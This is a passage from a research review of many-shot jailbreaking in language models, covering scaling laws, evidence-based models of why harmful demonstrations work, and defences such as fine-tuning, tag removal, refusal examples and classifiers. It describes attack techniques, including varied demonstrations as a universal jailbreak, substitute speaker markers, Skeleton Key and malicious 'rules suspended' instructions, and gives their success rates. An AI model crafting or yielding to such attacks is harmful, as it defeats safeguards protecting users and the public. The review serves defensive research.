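By the same law, if a second jailbreak halved C, an attack with an exponent of 0.25 would need only a sixteenth as many demonstrations. Anil and colleagues tried combining many-shot jailbreaking with two other attacks. In the first, they modified each demonstration with an instruction that set the model's helpfulness against its safety training, and harmful responses became more likely at every prompt length. In the second, they added a string of tokens found by a gradient search. The string greatly increased harmful responses when there were no demonstrations but had much less effect in longer prompts. They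 suspect that the string worked only in a particular position, and that each added demonstration moved it.

The power law and the formula from Wei and colleagues give very different predictions. Reducing λ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles −ln λ from 6.9 to 13.8, which roughly corresponds to doubling the initial NLL. The attacker then needs seven more demonstrations under the earlier formula, but 16 times as many under the power law with an exponent of 0.25. If each demonstration supplied the same amount of evidence, the line on the logarithmic graph would curve downwards ever more steeply. The measured lines were close to straight once there were enough demonstrations, which favours the power law and suggests that later demonstrations partly repeat what earlier ones conveyed.

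A fitted curve is reliable only within the range of its data. The data here extend to a few hundred demonstrations, so the calculation for 2,048 is an extrapolation.

### Topic and diversity

Someone who wants dangerous information usually doesn't have it, and so cannot write correct examples on the same subject. Anil and colleagues tested whether examples on other subjects would also work. They asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after showing it demonstrations from other categories of harmful request. Demonstrations about discrimination alone did not work, but a mix from every category except deception worked as well as demonstrations about deception. Results were similar for most of the other categories they tested.

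The model apparently generalizes more broadly when the demonstrations cover more subjects. Hundreds of discriminatory answers are consistent with an assistant that is merely prejudiced, but harmful answers on many subjects suggest one that will answer anything. The researchers think a long and varied enough set of demonstrations could serve as a "universal" jailbreak, which an attacker could use for any request.

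More recently, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of diverse demonstrations in attacks on models that accept both text and images, in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. When they drew the same number of demonstrations from eight categories of harm instead of one, the success rate of the text attack rose from 26% to 42% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 28% to 44% on Google's Gemini 3.5.

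Zhang and colleagues explain this with a version of the mixture model in which similar demonstrations count for less. The log-odds that the model is in its harmful mode are

L = L0 + Σ αi − Σ βj − Σ γij

where L0 is the model's starting tendency, which is strongly negative in a well-trained model, each αi is the evidence from one harmful demonstration, and each βj is the evidence from a harmless one. The last term subtracts an amount γij for every pair of harmful demonstrations that overlap in meaning. Varied demonstrations overlap less, so more of their evidence survives. The formula cannot hold for very long prompts, though. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of demonstrations, so a long enough series of similar examples would eventually make the model safer.

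They also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B by collecting its internal states under different sets of demonstrations and grouping them statistically. Two groups fit the data better than one, three or four. This is consistent with a safe mode and a harmful mode, but the groups could also reflect differences between the prompts.

### Format and model size

The standard attack repeats the markers that show who is speaking, and a developer could look for that repetition. Anil and colleagues therefore tried swapping the user and assistant markers, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". In the test involving insults, these changes moved the line up or down but hardly affected its slope. If anything, they made the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had used only the normal format. The researchers also found that the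 model's internal representations of the substitute markers became more like those of the real ones over the course of a prompt.

Users of many chat products can only imitate a conversation inside a single message. The results also suggest that this restriction may not hinder the attack much if the message can be long enough.

Among Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, the larger ones tended to have larger exponents and to need fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability of a successful jailbreak. This resembles the earlier findings that larger models adopt reversed labels more readily and that GPT-4 learned trigger words better than GPT-3.5.

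Size does not settle the matter by itself, because models also differ in how strongly they refuse at the start. With five demonstrations, the In-Context Attack succeeded 45% of the time on Vicuna-7B and only 1% of the time on GPT-4. Results from Zhang and colleagues for the Qwen3-VL family show both tendencies. These are the success rates of their text attack:

| Model | No demonstrations | 12 demonstrations | Increase |
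|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37% | 72% | 35 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 30% | 63% | 34 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21% | 62% | 40 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 21% | 60% | 39 points |

The two larger models started with lower rates and were still slightly safer after 12 demonstrations, but the demonstrations affected them somewhat more. If this trend continued, a long enough prompt would remove the larger models' advantage, but 12 demonstrations are too few to show whether it continues.

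### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues then measured how models learn from demonstrations unrelated to harm, using six sets of questions on logic, trivia, common sense, common misconceptions, the meaning of pronouns and fact-checking. The NLL of the right answer also fell as a power of the number of demonstrations on these sets.

Many-shot jailbreaking improves with more examples in the same way as answering trivia questions does. This suggests that it relies on the model's ordinary ability to predict from examples what kind of answer comes next. If it exploited a special loophole in safety training, there would be no particular reason for the two curves to match. The results on model size also fit the first explanation, since larger models learned faster from harmless examples too on many tasks.

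The evidence is circumstantial, because many unrelated processes follow power laws. To make the connection more plausible, Anil and colleagues analysed two simplified mechanisms based on induction heads and showed that both produce power laws. They did not test whether real models use either mechanism, and there is some reason to doubt it, since Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion weights. Ordinary in-context learning could still be responsible, through other components such as function vector heads.

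Researchers also disagree about how much of the effect comes from the content of the demonstrations and how much from the length of the prompt. If ordinary in-context learning is the main cause, the vulnerability will be hard to remove without weakening the model's ability to learn from legitimate examples. The same mechanism may let a model learn a company's filing system from a hundred examples and learn to answer harmful requests from a hundred others.

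### Newer models

Claude 2.0 and the original GPT-4 are obsolete, and developers have known about the attack for years. Anil and colleagues described it to many of the other companies at a meeting. Public measurements on recent models are less complete than the original study, and their results conflict.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the model without the additional safeguards used in its products. Some tests used a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, and half of those prompts came from an attacker not used in Astra's training. Other tests used attackers that adapted their approach over several turns. The section on jailbreaks gives no separate result for attacks that use demonstrations, so it doesn't show how Astra responds to a few hundred harmful examples.

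*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, without any added defence, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded about 10% of the time on both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a test with up to 256 demonstrations, the rate rose to 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. These models were no longer the newest when the study appeared, but they resisted the attack far better than Claude 2.0 had. The paper reports using 32 demonstrations for the 10% figures, but this is uncertain because it attributes the same success rates for two smaller models to 32 demonstrations in one place and to 64 or 256 in another.

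The attack by Zhang and colleagues did much better against newer models with far fewer demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, image | Gemini 3.5, text | Gemini 3.5, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 16% | 19% | 20% |
| 4 | 29% | 34% | 38% | 39% |
| 8 | 36% | 44% | 40% | 47% |
| 12 | 47% | 52% | 51% | 56% |

In the text attack on GPT-5.4, the first four demonstrations raised the success rate about as much as the next eight, another sign of diminishing returns. The mix of demonstrations also mattered. When only two of eight were harmful, the text attack succeeded 12% of the time on GPT-5.4, barely more than with no demonstrations. Someone who can tamper with only a small part of a shared collection may therefore gain little from adding harmful replies to it.

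These figures measure the combined effect of the demonstrations and the small changes that the attack makes to the text or images. With eight demonstrations, stronger changes raised the success rate of the text attack on GPT-5.4 from 35% to 52%. *We broke GPT-5.4 safety with 10 examples and 2 words*, a study by the vendor Adversa AI, likewise reports that a specially structured prompt containing a few examples often worked on GPT-5.4 but not on the older GPT-5.

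The gap between these results and the 10% to 12% in Chen and colleagues' tests probably has several causes, since the studies used different models, requests and attack methods. Developers may have made plain lists of harmful questions and answers much less effective, while demonstrations may still help attackers who combine them with other techniques. To test this, researchers would need to run the plain and modified attacks on the same current model, with the same requests and several hundred demonstrations per prompt.

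## Whether the examples' content or the prompt's length weakens refusals

A prompt with hundreds of harmful examples is also very long, so either feature could explain why a many-shot jailbreak succeeds. The examples may act as evidence about which behaviour the prompt calls for, or models may refuse less reliably when the prompt is long. The difference matters for defence because a filter that looks for harmful examples could stop an attack that depends on their content, but not one that works equally well with harmless filler.

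### Demonstrations as evidence

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the idea of evidence into a formula. They suppose that a model is uncertain which of several behaviours produced the text so far. By Bayes' theorem, each behaviour gets a weight equal to its prior probability times the probability that it would have produced all the examples. The model predicts the next answer by averaging over the behaviours with those weights. For two behaviours, the probability of another answer like the ones in the demonstrations is

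p(n) = (ρ₊·P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊·P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn))

Here n is the number of demonstrations, ρ₊ is the prior of the behaviour they illustrate, and ρ₋ is the prior of the alternative. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the demonstrated kind of answer under each behaviour, and K measures how much the model learns from one demonstration. The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical.

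If ρ₊ is 0.001, P₊ is 0.9, P₋ is 0.01 and K is 1, the probability of the demonstrated answer is 1% with no demonstrations, 8% with one and 80% with two. Real models learn much more slowly. When Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, K was between 0.02 and 0.07 on harmful requests and malevolent personality tests. With K at 0.05, reaching 80% in this example would take 40 demonstrations.

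In the formula, safety training might lower ρ₊ or P₊. If it lowers only ρ₊, the model starts out less likely to comply, but enough demonstrations will bring the harmful behaviour back. If it lowers P₊, the harmful answer stays unlikely even after the demonstrations have shifted the model to the harmful behaviour.

Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences from five sources, each with its own statistical patterns, then fine-tuned them on one source to suppress the patterns of the other four. Modest fine-tuning shifted the models' priors sharply towards that source but left their knowledge of the others largely intact, so examples in the prompt could revive the suppressed patterns. More fine-tuning eventually prevented this, though larger models needed more of it. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one output over another, changed more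 of what the models knew and even lowered P₊ for the favoured source.

Arora and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the prior on unsafe behaviours, but the estimated weight on those behaviours still approached its maximum with enough demonstrations. They conclude that instruction tuning only changes the prior.

Their fitted values don't fully support the word "merely". On harmful requests, P₊ was 0.85 for the base model and 0.39 for the tuned one. On the three personality tests, K fell by more than half. P₊ and K are hard to interpret separately because the speed of learning depends on K·ln(P₊/P₋), so a lower K can offset a wider gap between the two probabilities. The fit on harmful requests was also rough, with a typical error of 19% of the average probability, compared with about 2% on the personality tests. The researchers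 scored a harmful answer only by the probability of a fixed opening phrase that every demonstration shared, so the model may partly have been learning to repeat the phrase. The finding that demonstrations can revive a suppressed behaviour is better supported than the claim that training changes only the prior.

### The two-mode model

The September 2026 model from Zhang and colleagues, with its safe and harmful modes, applies the same reasoning. If every demonstration is harmful and supplies the same amount of evidence α, then after k demonstrations

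log-odds of the harmful mode = ln(λ / (1 − λ)) + k·α

where λ is the prior probability of the harmful mode. With λ = 0.001, the starting log-odds are −6.9. If α is 0.1, about 69 demonstrations bring the log-odds to zero, which means even odds. The change is fairly sudden, since the probability of the harmful mode is 5% after 40 demonstrations and 96% after 100.

Neither mode has to produce harmful answers every time. If the harmful mode does so with probability p_h and the safe mode with probability p_s, the attack's success rate is

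success rate = p_s + (p_h − p_s) · P(harmful mode)

According to the model, success should rise with the number of harmful demonstrations, their share of the total, their variety, and how strongly each one points to the harmful mode. Zhang and colleagues found all four trends in seven models that accept text and images, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of these trends are weak evidence for the model, because almost any theory in which harmful examples help would predict them.

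The test that varied the share of harmful demonstrations gives better evidence on whether content or length matters, because it kept the number of demonstrations at eight. On GPT-5.4, the text attack succeeded 12% of the time when two of the eight were harmful, 29% when four were, and 36% when all eight were. Differences in length cannot easily explain that rise.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a formula of this kind to some of their results and used it to predict the rest, with an average error of 3.1 percentage points. Spreading the demonstrations over several conversation turns gave the same upward trend on Qwen3-VL-8B. But with eight demonstrations, the text attack succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 53% when they were all in one prompt.

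The diminishing returns in the text attack on GPT-5.4 fit less well with the assumption that each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence. If the success rate roughly estimates the probability of the harmful mode, the first four demonstrations added 1.2 to the log-odds, while the next eight added only 0.8 in total. The experiments also stopped at 12 demonstrations and used modified text and images, so they don't test the model on long, plain prompts.

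### Reconciling evidence with the power law

As the comparison with the formula from Wei and colleagues showed, constant evidence per demonstration does not produce the power law that Anil and colleagues measured. The evidence account fits the power law better if later demonstrations supply less evidence. Bigelow and colleagues use a model in which the total evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations:

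L = L₀ + g·k^(1−s)

Here L is the log-odds of the harmful mode, L₀ is its starting value, g sets the strength of the evidence, and s is between 0 and 1. If s is 0.5, the total evidence grows with the square root of k, so making L₀ twice as negative quadruples the number of demonstrations needed for even odds. If every demonstration added the same amount of evidence, that number would only double.

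This is still not exactly a power law. To get one, the total has to grow with the logarithm of k, which is the limiting case as s approaches 1. Suppose also that the harmful mode always gives the harmful answer to a yes-or-no question, while the safe mode never does. Once L is well above zero, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of that answer is approximately e^(−L):

L = L₀ + a·ln k, so NLL ≈ e^(−L) = e^(−L₀)·k^(−a)

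Here a is the exponent in the power law, and e^(−L₀) corresponds to its constant C. The kth demonstration then adds about a/k, so the hundredth adds a tenth as much as the tenth. Overlap between demonstrations could be one reason for the decline.

Bigelow and colleagues tested their version on Llama 3.1 8B, using five personality traits and up to 128 demonstrations. They also pushed the model towards or away from each trait by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal state, a technique called activation steering. This moved the point at which the model's answers switched, much as a different prior would. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 on data not used for fitting, which covered new steering strengths but not longer prompts.

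Existing measurements are not precise enough to identify the right curve. Arora and colleagues compared their formula with a power law and two other curves on seven Llama and Gemma models. Average errors ranged only from 16.0% to 16.8% of the mean probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. In the small transformers, their formula best predicted a whole curve from its first 5%, but the power law did slightly better on average when given the first 10%. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

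### Harmless and meaningless filler

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that a prompt's length matters more than its content. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful examples, harmless questions and answers, essays, or meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. Each prompt ended with one of 50 harmful requests, chosen because models refused them without examples in the prompt. They used a judge model to classify whether each response complied.

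Most of the tests began with a malicious instruction, which told the model that its safety rules were suspended. With that instruction and no examples, Llama 3.1 70B complied with about 3% of the requests. The table shows its success rates as the researchers added examples of about 250 tokens each:

| Content of the examples | 1 example | 8 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful answers | 47% | 4% | 1% | 4% | 85% |
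| One harmful answer, repeated | 32% | 19% | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| Varied harmless answers | 83% | 90% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| One harmless answer, repeated | 66% | 52% | 49% | 21% | 85% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 5% | 61% | 14% | 0% | 76% |

Harmless examples weakened refusals more than harmful ones in many of these comparisons, and a single harmless example repeated 512 times worked as well as 512 different harmful ones. Continuous placeholder text worked even better at full length, with a success rate of 95%. These results don't fit a simple account in which only harmful demonstrations count as evidence for a harmful mode.

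The table also doesn't fit the idea that refusals weaken steadily as prompts get longer. One harmless example raised the success rate from 3% to 83%, but with 256 such examples, which took up more than 60,000 tokens, it was zero. The best evidence for an effect of length is the jump between 256 and 512 examples, where the prompt approached the model's context limit and the success rate rose whatever the examples contained.

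Kim and colleagues also varied the number of harmful examples while keeping the total at about 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 88% of requests after 128 long examples, 85% after 512 medium ones, and 80% after 2,048 short ones. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompt's length matters more than the number of examples. But longer examples can also give the model more evidence. In Arora and colleagues' artificial data, models learned more from each example when the examples were longer, so a given amount of text could supply similar evidence however an attacker divides it.

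The malicious instruction complicates the comparison further because it already told the model to answer everything, and a few harmless exchanges may have been enough to get the model to start following it. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that the examples encourage a general tendency to respond. With an ordinary instruction to be helpful, harmful examples hardly worked until the prompt was nearly full. At 512 examples, the success rate was 92% for Qwen2.5-7B and 78% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 22% for Qwen2.5-14B, 4% for Qwen2.5-72B, and zero for two smaller Llama models. The filler comparisons used the malicious instruction, so they don't show that harmless text alone would make a model comply.

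Previous safety training may also have made harmful examples unusually weak in these tests. Kim and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 had been trained to resist many-shot jailbreaking. When they gave the 70B model a stronger jailbreak instruction, it complied with 87% of requests with no examples, but with only 6% after 16 harmful examples. The harmful examples apparently restored its refusals. In the base version of the 8B model, which had not had this training, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as the evidence account would predict. After instruction tuning, harmless examples worked better.

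Longer prompts did not weaken every model's refusals. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers tested with its filters off, complied with 46% of requests after four harmful examples and 31% after 512. When the prompt repeated one harmless example instead, the attack's success rate peaked at 29% and then fell to 3% at full length.

A general weakening of refusals also cannot explain many-shot results that don't involve refusing. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations got Claude 2.0 to insult people who had asked harmless questions, which becoming worse at refusing would not explain. Nor would it explain the results of Bigelow and colleagues' personality tests. "Yes" was the malevolent answer to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so the model had to pick up from the examples which kind of person was answering. The examples' content therefore seems necessary for those behaviours,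 while a prompt close to the model's context limit can weaken some models' refusals for other reasons.

### The dispute over diversity

The two explanations also imply different effects of variety among the examples. Variety determined the outcome in Anil and colleagues' test on Claude 2.0, but Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a varied set over sets limited to one of six topics.

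Results for individual models still differ a good deal by topic. At full length, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 100% of requests after examples about crime, 85% after the varied set, and only 43% after examples about discrimination, the same topic that failed on Claude 2.0. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates ranged from 46% after examples about psychological harm to 96% after examples about cybersecurity. The varied set did not produce the highest compliance rate for either model.

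The two studies also measured different things. Anil and colleagues tested whether compliance would carry over to a subject missing from the demonstrations, while Kim and colleagues scored each set of demonstrations against the same 50 requests as a group. The malicious instruction in Kim and colleagues' tests also told the model to answer on any subject, so varied examples had less to add.

They suggest that the source of the examples could be another cause. They took theirs mostly from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones. If the attack depends on unfamiliar harmful material, public examples might work less well because models may have been trained on them. Neither study tested this by giving both kinds of example to the same model. The models also differed, since Claude 2.0 came out before many-shot jailbreaking was widely known, and Llama 3.1 was trained to resist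 it.

The choice of metric probably explains less of this dispute, because Anil and colleagues' test of diversity counted harmful responses, so both sides rely on success rates. Kim and colleagues have good reason to prefer success rates to NLL. As they added examples, the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily for Llama 3.1 8B while its success rate stayed close to zero for most of the range. A falling NLL may partly mean that the model has learned the wording and layout of the answers without becoming much more likely to comply.

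Variety helped the attack on all seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested. This may be because the evidence in varied examples overlaps less, but a wider range of categories is also more likely to include one that matches the final request. Anil and colleagues' design avoids that problem, so it gives better evidence that variety itself helps. Variety may help most when the attacker has no examples on the target subject and no other instruction pushing the model to comply.

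### An experiment to separate content from length

A clearer test would vary content and length independently on the same models. Researchers could fix the prompt at several lengths, from about 1,000 tokens up to the model's limit, and change the share of harmful examples at each length, filling the rest with harmless answers, refusals or meaningless text. If the examples work as evidence, the attack's success rate should rise with the harmful share at every length, and using refusals as filler should lower it. If length matters instead, the success rate should depend on the number of tokens and change little with the filler.

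Researchers could also keep a fixed set of 32 harmful demonstrations and add neutral text between them. If the demonstrations work as evidence, the success rate should change little, or fall if the padding makes the pattern harder to detect, whereas it should rise if length itself weakens refusals. Each condition would need an ordinary instruction as well as a malicious one, since the filler may make the model more likely to obey only the malicious one. Measuring both refusals and a behaviour such as insulting the user would show whether a long prompt makes the model adopt the demonstrated conduct or only makes it less likely to refuse.

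## Attempts to stop attacks by demonstration

Anil and colleagues found that more safety training forces attackers who use many-shot jailbreaking to write longer prompts but does not stop them. They followed models through the two usual stages of training: supervised training on example conversations, and reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that a separate model scores highly. Harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained no demonstrations, but adding demonstrations still made them more likely at the same rate as before. Training raised the power law's intercept, where the curve starts, but did not change its exponent, which sets how quickly the curve falls.

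They then trained models on the attack itself. In a supervised experiment, the training data paired prompts containing up to ten harmful demonstrations with harmless replies. In a reinforcement learning experiment on a smaller version of Claude 2.0, attacks with up to ten demonstrations replaced the usual harmful requests, and the scoring model penalised harmful replies. When the researchers tested the supervised model on attacks with up to 30 demonstrations, the intercept had risen but the exponent had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning had the same effect.

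Raising the intercept means an attack needs more demonstrations, but the curve still falls, so a long enough prompt will make the model comply. Lowering the exponent would do more. Halving it would square the number of demonstrations needed, from 128 to 16,384 for example, and an exponent of zero would make extra demonstrations useless. The exponent is therefore a better test of a defence than the success rate at any single prompt length.

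Raising the intercept may be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts. Developers could therefore lower the limit on prompt length, but users would lose the benefits of long prompts. A second jailbreak can also bring the intercept back down. Anil and colleagues concluded that a lasting fix would have to lower the exponent or raise K, the floor that the curve approaches, but their training did neither.

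### Training on longer attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the slope by training the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks with 8 to 65 demonstrations, each followed by a refusal or a polite answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

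They combined this training with tag removal, in which the company running the model strips the markers that show who is speaking from any text a user submits. An attacker then has to invent substitute markers, so half of the training attacks used made-up ones. The table shows the share of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the longest attacks, which had 28 demonstrations in the third set of harmful requests and 48 in the others:

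| Test set | No defence | Tag removal | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

In three of the four sets, using both defences stopped harmful answers from becoming more likely as the prompt grew. In the first set they still became more likely, but the slope was shallower (−0.013, compared with −0.022 with tag removal alone). From this slope, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this out of reach because, by their account, the model's limit is 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, which would leave room for an attack of the estimated length.

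The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery never tested an attack longer than those in their training data. Training on short attacks may flatten the slope over the lengths it covers but give little protection against longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery instead suggest that their model generalised because its training included made-up markers.

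Both studies tracked the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, but only Ackerman and Panickssery also had judges read what the trained model wrote. An unchanged exponent does not measure how often the Claude models would have complied after training.

The results on tag removal conflict more directly. On Claude 2.0, changing the markers hardly affected the slope and, if anything, helped the attacker. On Llama 3.1 8B, it eliminated nearly all the jailbreaks in the three sets of harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a model this small has trouble reading a conversation with unfamiliar markers. If so, tag removal will protect larger models less, and defenders will have to rely more on training. Nobody has yet trained a large model on attacks with dozens of demonstrations and tested it on attacks with hundreds, which would settle the matter.

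### What the training cost

A model could resist these attacks by refusing harmless requests or by ignoring examples, so Ackerman and Panickssery checked for both. They used 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that sounded harmful. The trained model refused fewer of the harmless requests than the original did, and at least as many of the harmful ones. To test in-context learning, they showed the model up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "odds" and "evens", with no instructions. The trained model did as well as the original on this test.

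These checks are encouraging but narrow. The training data included number-sequence puzzles, so the model had already been trained on something close to the in-context test. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test, barely changed (7.85 before training and 7.73 after). But when judges compared replies from long, ordinary conversations side by side, they preferred the original model's by at least 53% to 22%.

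The researchers also tried adding fixed sets of numbers to the model's internal states to help it distinguish the user's text from its own. Small additions had no effect, and larger ones disrupted both the attack and ordinary learning from the prompt. They also tried training the model to predict the harmful replies inside the attacks as well as the final refusal. This flattened the slopes very well, but they abandoned the method because the model might have been learning to behave badly.

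### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

Application developers often cannot retrain the model they use, but they can add text to the prompt. Wei and colleagues proposed the In-Context Defense, which places one or two examples of refusal before the user's message. It worked well against some jailbreaks that do not rely on demonstrations. For example, two refusals cut the success rate of an attack that uses a machine-generated string of tokens from 60% to 4% on Vicuna-7B. Against an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, the rate fell from 20% to 2% on GPT-4, but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. The added text had little effect on ordinary performance and lengthened response times by no more than 2%.

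Harmful demonstrations were harder to counter. These are the success rates on Vicuna-7B:

| Harmful demonstrations | No defence | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% |

Anil and colleagues tried the same defence on requests involving deception, against a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations. It lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%.

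The mathematics that Wei and colleagues used for the attack helps to explain this. They prove that, to bring the model's expected harmfulness within ε of its safe behaviour, it is enough to have

k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

refusals, where λ is the initial weight on harmful behaviour and Δ is the least evidence that each refusal supplies. Since λ is close to zero in a safety-trained model, the middle term almost vanishes. With the values used earlier for the attack (Δ = 1, λ = 0.001, ε = 0.1), three refusals are enough, compared with ten harmful demonstrations.

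That result applies when the prompt contains only refusals. If it also contains harmful demonstrations, each refusal cancels some of their evidence. If every example counted equally, two refusals would offset only two of 205 harmful demonstrations, leaving 203. A defence that looks strong against a short attack can therefore look weak against a long one.

A written warning worked far better than example refusals. When Anil and colleagues added warnings about jailbreaks before and after the prompt, the 205-shot attack succeeded only 2% of the time. The reason is unclear, because the warning was an instruction and also appeared on both sides of the demonstrations, whereas the refusals came only before them. The researchers left it to later work to test how the warning affects ordinary use, where it might well make the model refuse harmless requests.

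Later studies placed the protective text closer to the start of the model's answer. Chen and colleagues add a single refusal after the user's request, a method they call SafeEnd. They report that it makes several attacks substantially less successful. They chose this method after tracking the internal state that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B formed for a fixed harmful request. As the number of harmful demonstrations rose from 1 to 16, that state moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones. They liken this shift to the effect of fine-tuning the model on the same demonstrations, and argue that one refusal can reverse it because safety training links refusals to a small, well-defined set of internal states.

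In the formula they use to explain the defence, the added refusal changes the model's representation of the request. But a model that reads from left to right has already processed the request before it reaches the refusal, so the refusal can affect only what comes after it, including the answer. The defence may still work, though probably for a simpler reason, such as the strong influence of recent text.

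### Choosing what to insert, and when

A fixed refusal example may have little in common with the attack it is supposed to counter, so several of the In-Context Defense researchers developed a version that selects its examples. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 50,000 harmful requests with refusals. A retrieval program finds the entries most similar to each new prompt and places them before it, along with an instruction to answer safely.

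Against 50 harmful demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 45.4% to 7.4%, ranging from 0.5% on Llama to 14% on Qwen. Fixed refusals reduced the average to 20.3% and a written safety reminder reduced it to 21.3%, so the reminder had no advantage over refusals in this test.

Developers can also update the collection without retraining when a new kind of jailbreak appears. The researchers simulated this by adding 100 examples of each of three new attacks. One of them, Skeleton Key, instructs the model to attach a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing. Its success rate fell from 53.4% to 20.4%, while fixed refusals reduced it only to 40.8%.

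Average scores on general knowledge and school mathematics changed by about a point or less. On a programming test, Llama's score fell by 4.3 points and Qwen's rose by 11.6, so the effect there is hard to judge. The retrieval program relied on a model about as large as the ones it protected, so memory use nearly doubled, from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes, and a standard set of questions took 81.4 seconds instead of 48.9.

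Adding safe examples to every prompt can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. When Zhang and colleagues added eight, the average score on tests of image understanding fell from 79.1 to 76.8 for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and from 59.2 to 56.1 for the smallest model in the family. In September 2026 they proposed adding examples only when a prompt looks risky. A small detector scores each prompt for harmfulness. The system leaves prompts with low scores unchanged and immediately refuses those with very high scores. For scores in between, it adds five safe demonstrations just before the user's question. These serve as evidence for the safe mode in the researchers' two-mode model.

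These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B against the text attack:

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 72.1 |
| Refusal examples in every prompt | 41.0% | 71.6 |
| Other safe demonstrations in every prompt | 36.5% | 70.3 |
| Safe demonstrations only for risky prompts | 24.4% | 71.5 |

The selective method more than halved the attack's success rate but lowered ordinary performance by 0.6 points. It also lengthened response times by 9% to 18%, depending on the model. Most of the benefit came from the added demonstrations. The attack succeeded 30.1% of the time with the demonstrations alone and 45.1% of the time with immediate refusals alone.

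Even so, nearly a quarter of the attacks worked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of safe demonstrations is less effective when the harmful ones cover many subjects. In one of their examples, only the selective method worked against harmful demonstrations from two categories, and no defence worked against those from four. They decided against having the detector delete harmful demonstrations because deletion might also damage legitimate prompts.

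### Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A classifier that reads the prompt or the answer can block an attack without changing how the protected model learns from examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how quickly developers could update an input classifier after seeing a new attack. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak types, including many-shot jailbreaks, and had a language model write 1,000 variations per type. They then retrained the classifier on these variations.

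Averaged over three protected models, retraining cut the success rate by 99.6% on the same types of attack and by 93.6% on modified versions, such as a many-shot attack with more demonstrations. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. The average success rate was about 12% when the researchers retrained on the original examples alone and 1.3% when they also included the variations.

Peng and colleagues point out that this approach depends on noticing an attack soon after it first succeeds. It suits cases where each harmful answer does limited damage, but not cases where a single answer could be disastrous.

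Input classifiers have a further problem with many-shot attacks because they must read the same long prompt as the model. *LongGuard* (2026) examines how safety classifiers fail on long inputs and proposes a remedy that requires no retraining. Output classifiers can avoid this problem because dangerous instructions look much the same whether the attacker needed five demonstrations or 500 to get them.

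Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that uses both an input classifier and an output classifier. Its developers wrote rules for which categories of content to allow and forbid, then used them to generate training data. The output classifier checks each answer as the model produces it, and the paper lists many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks it mitigates. The input classifier looks for attempts to get around the output classifier.

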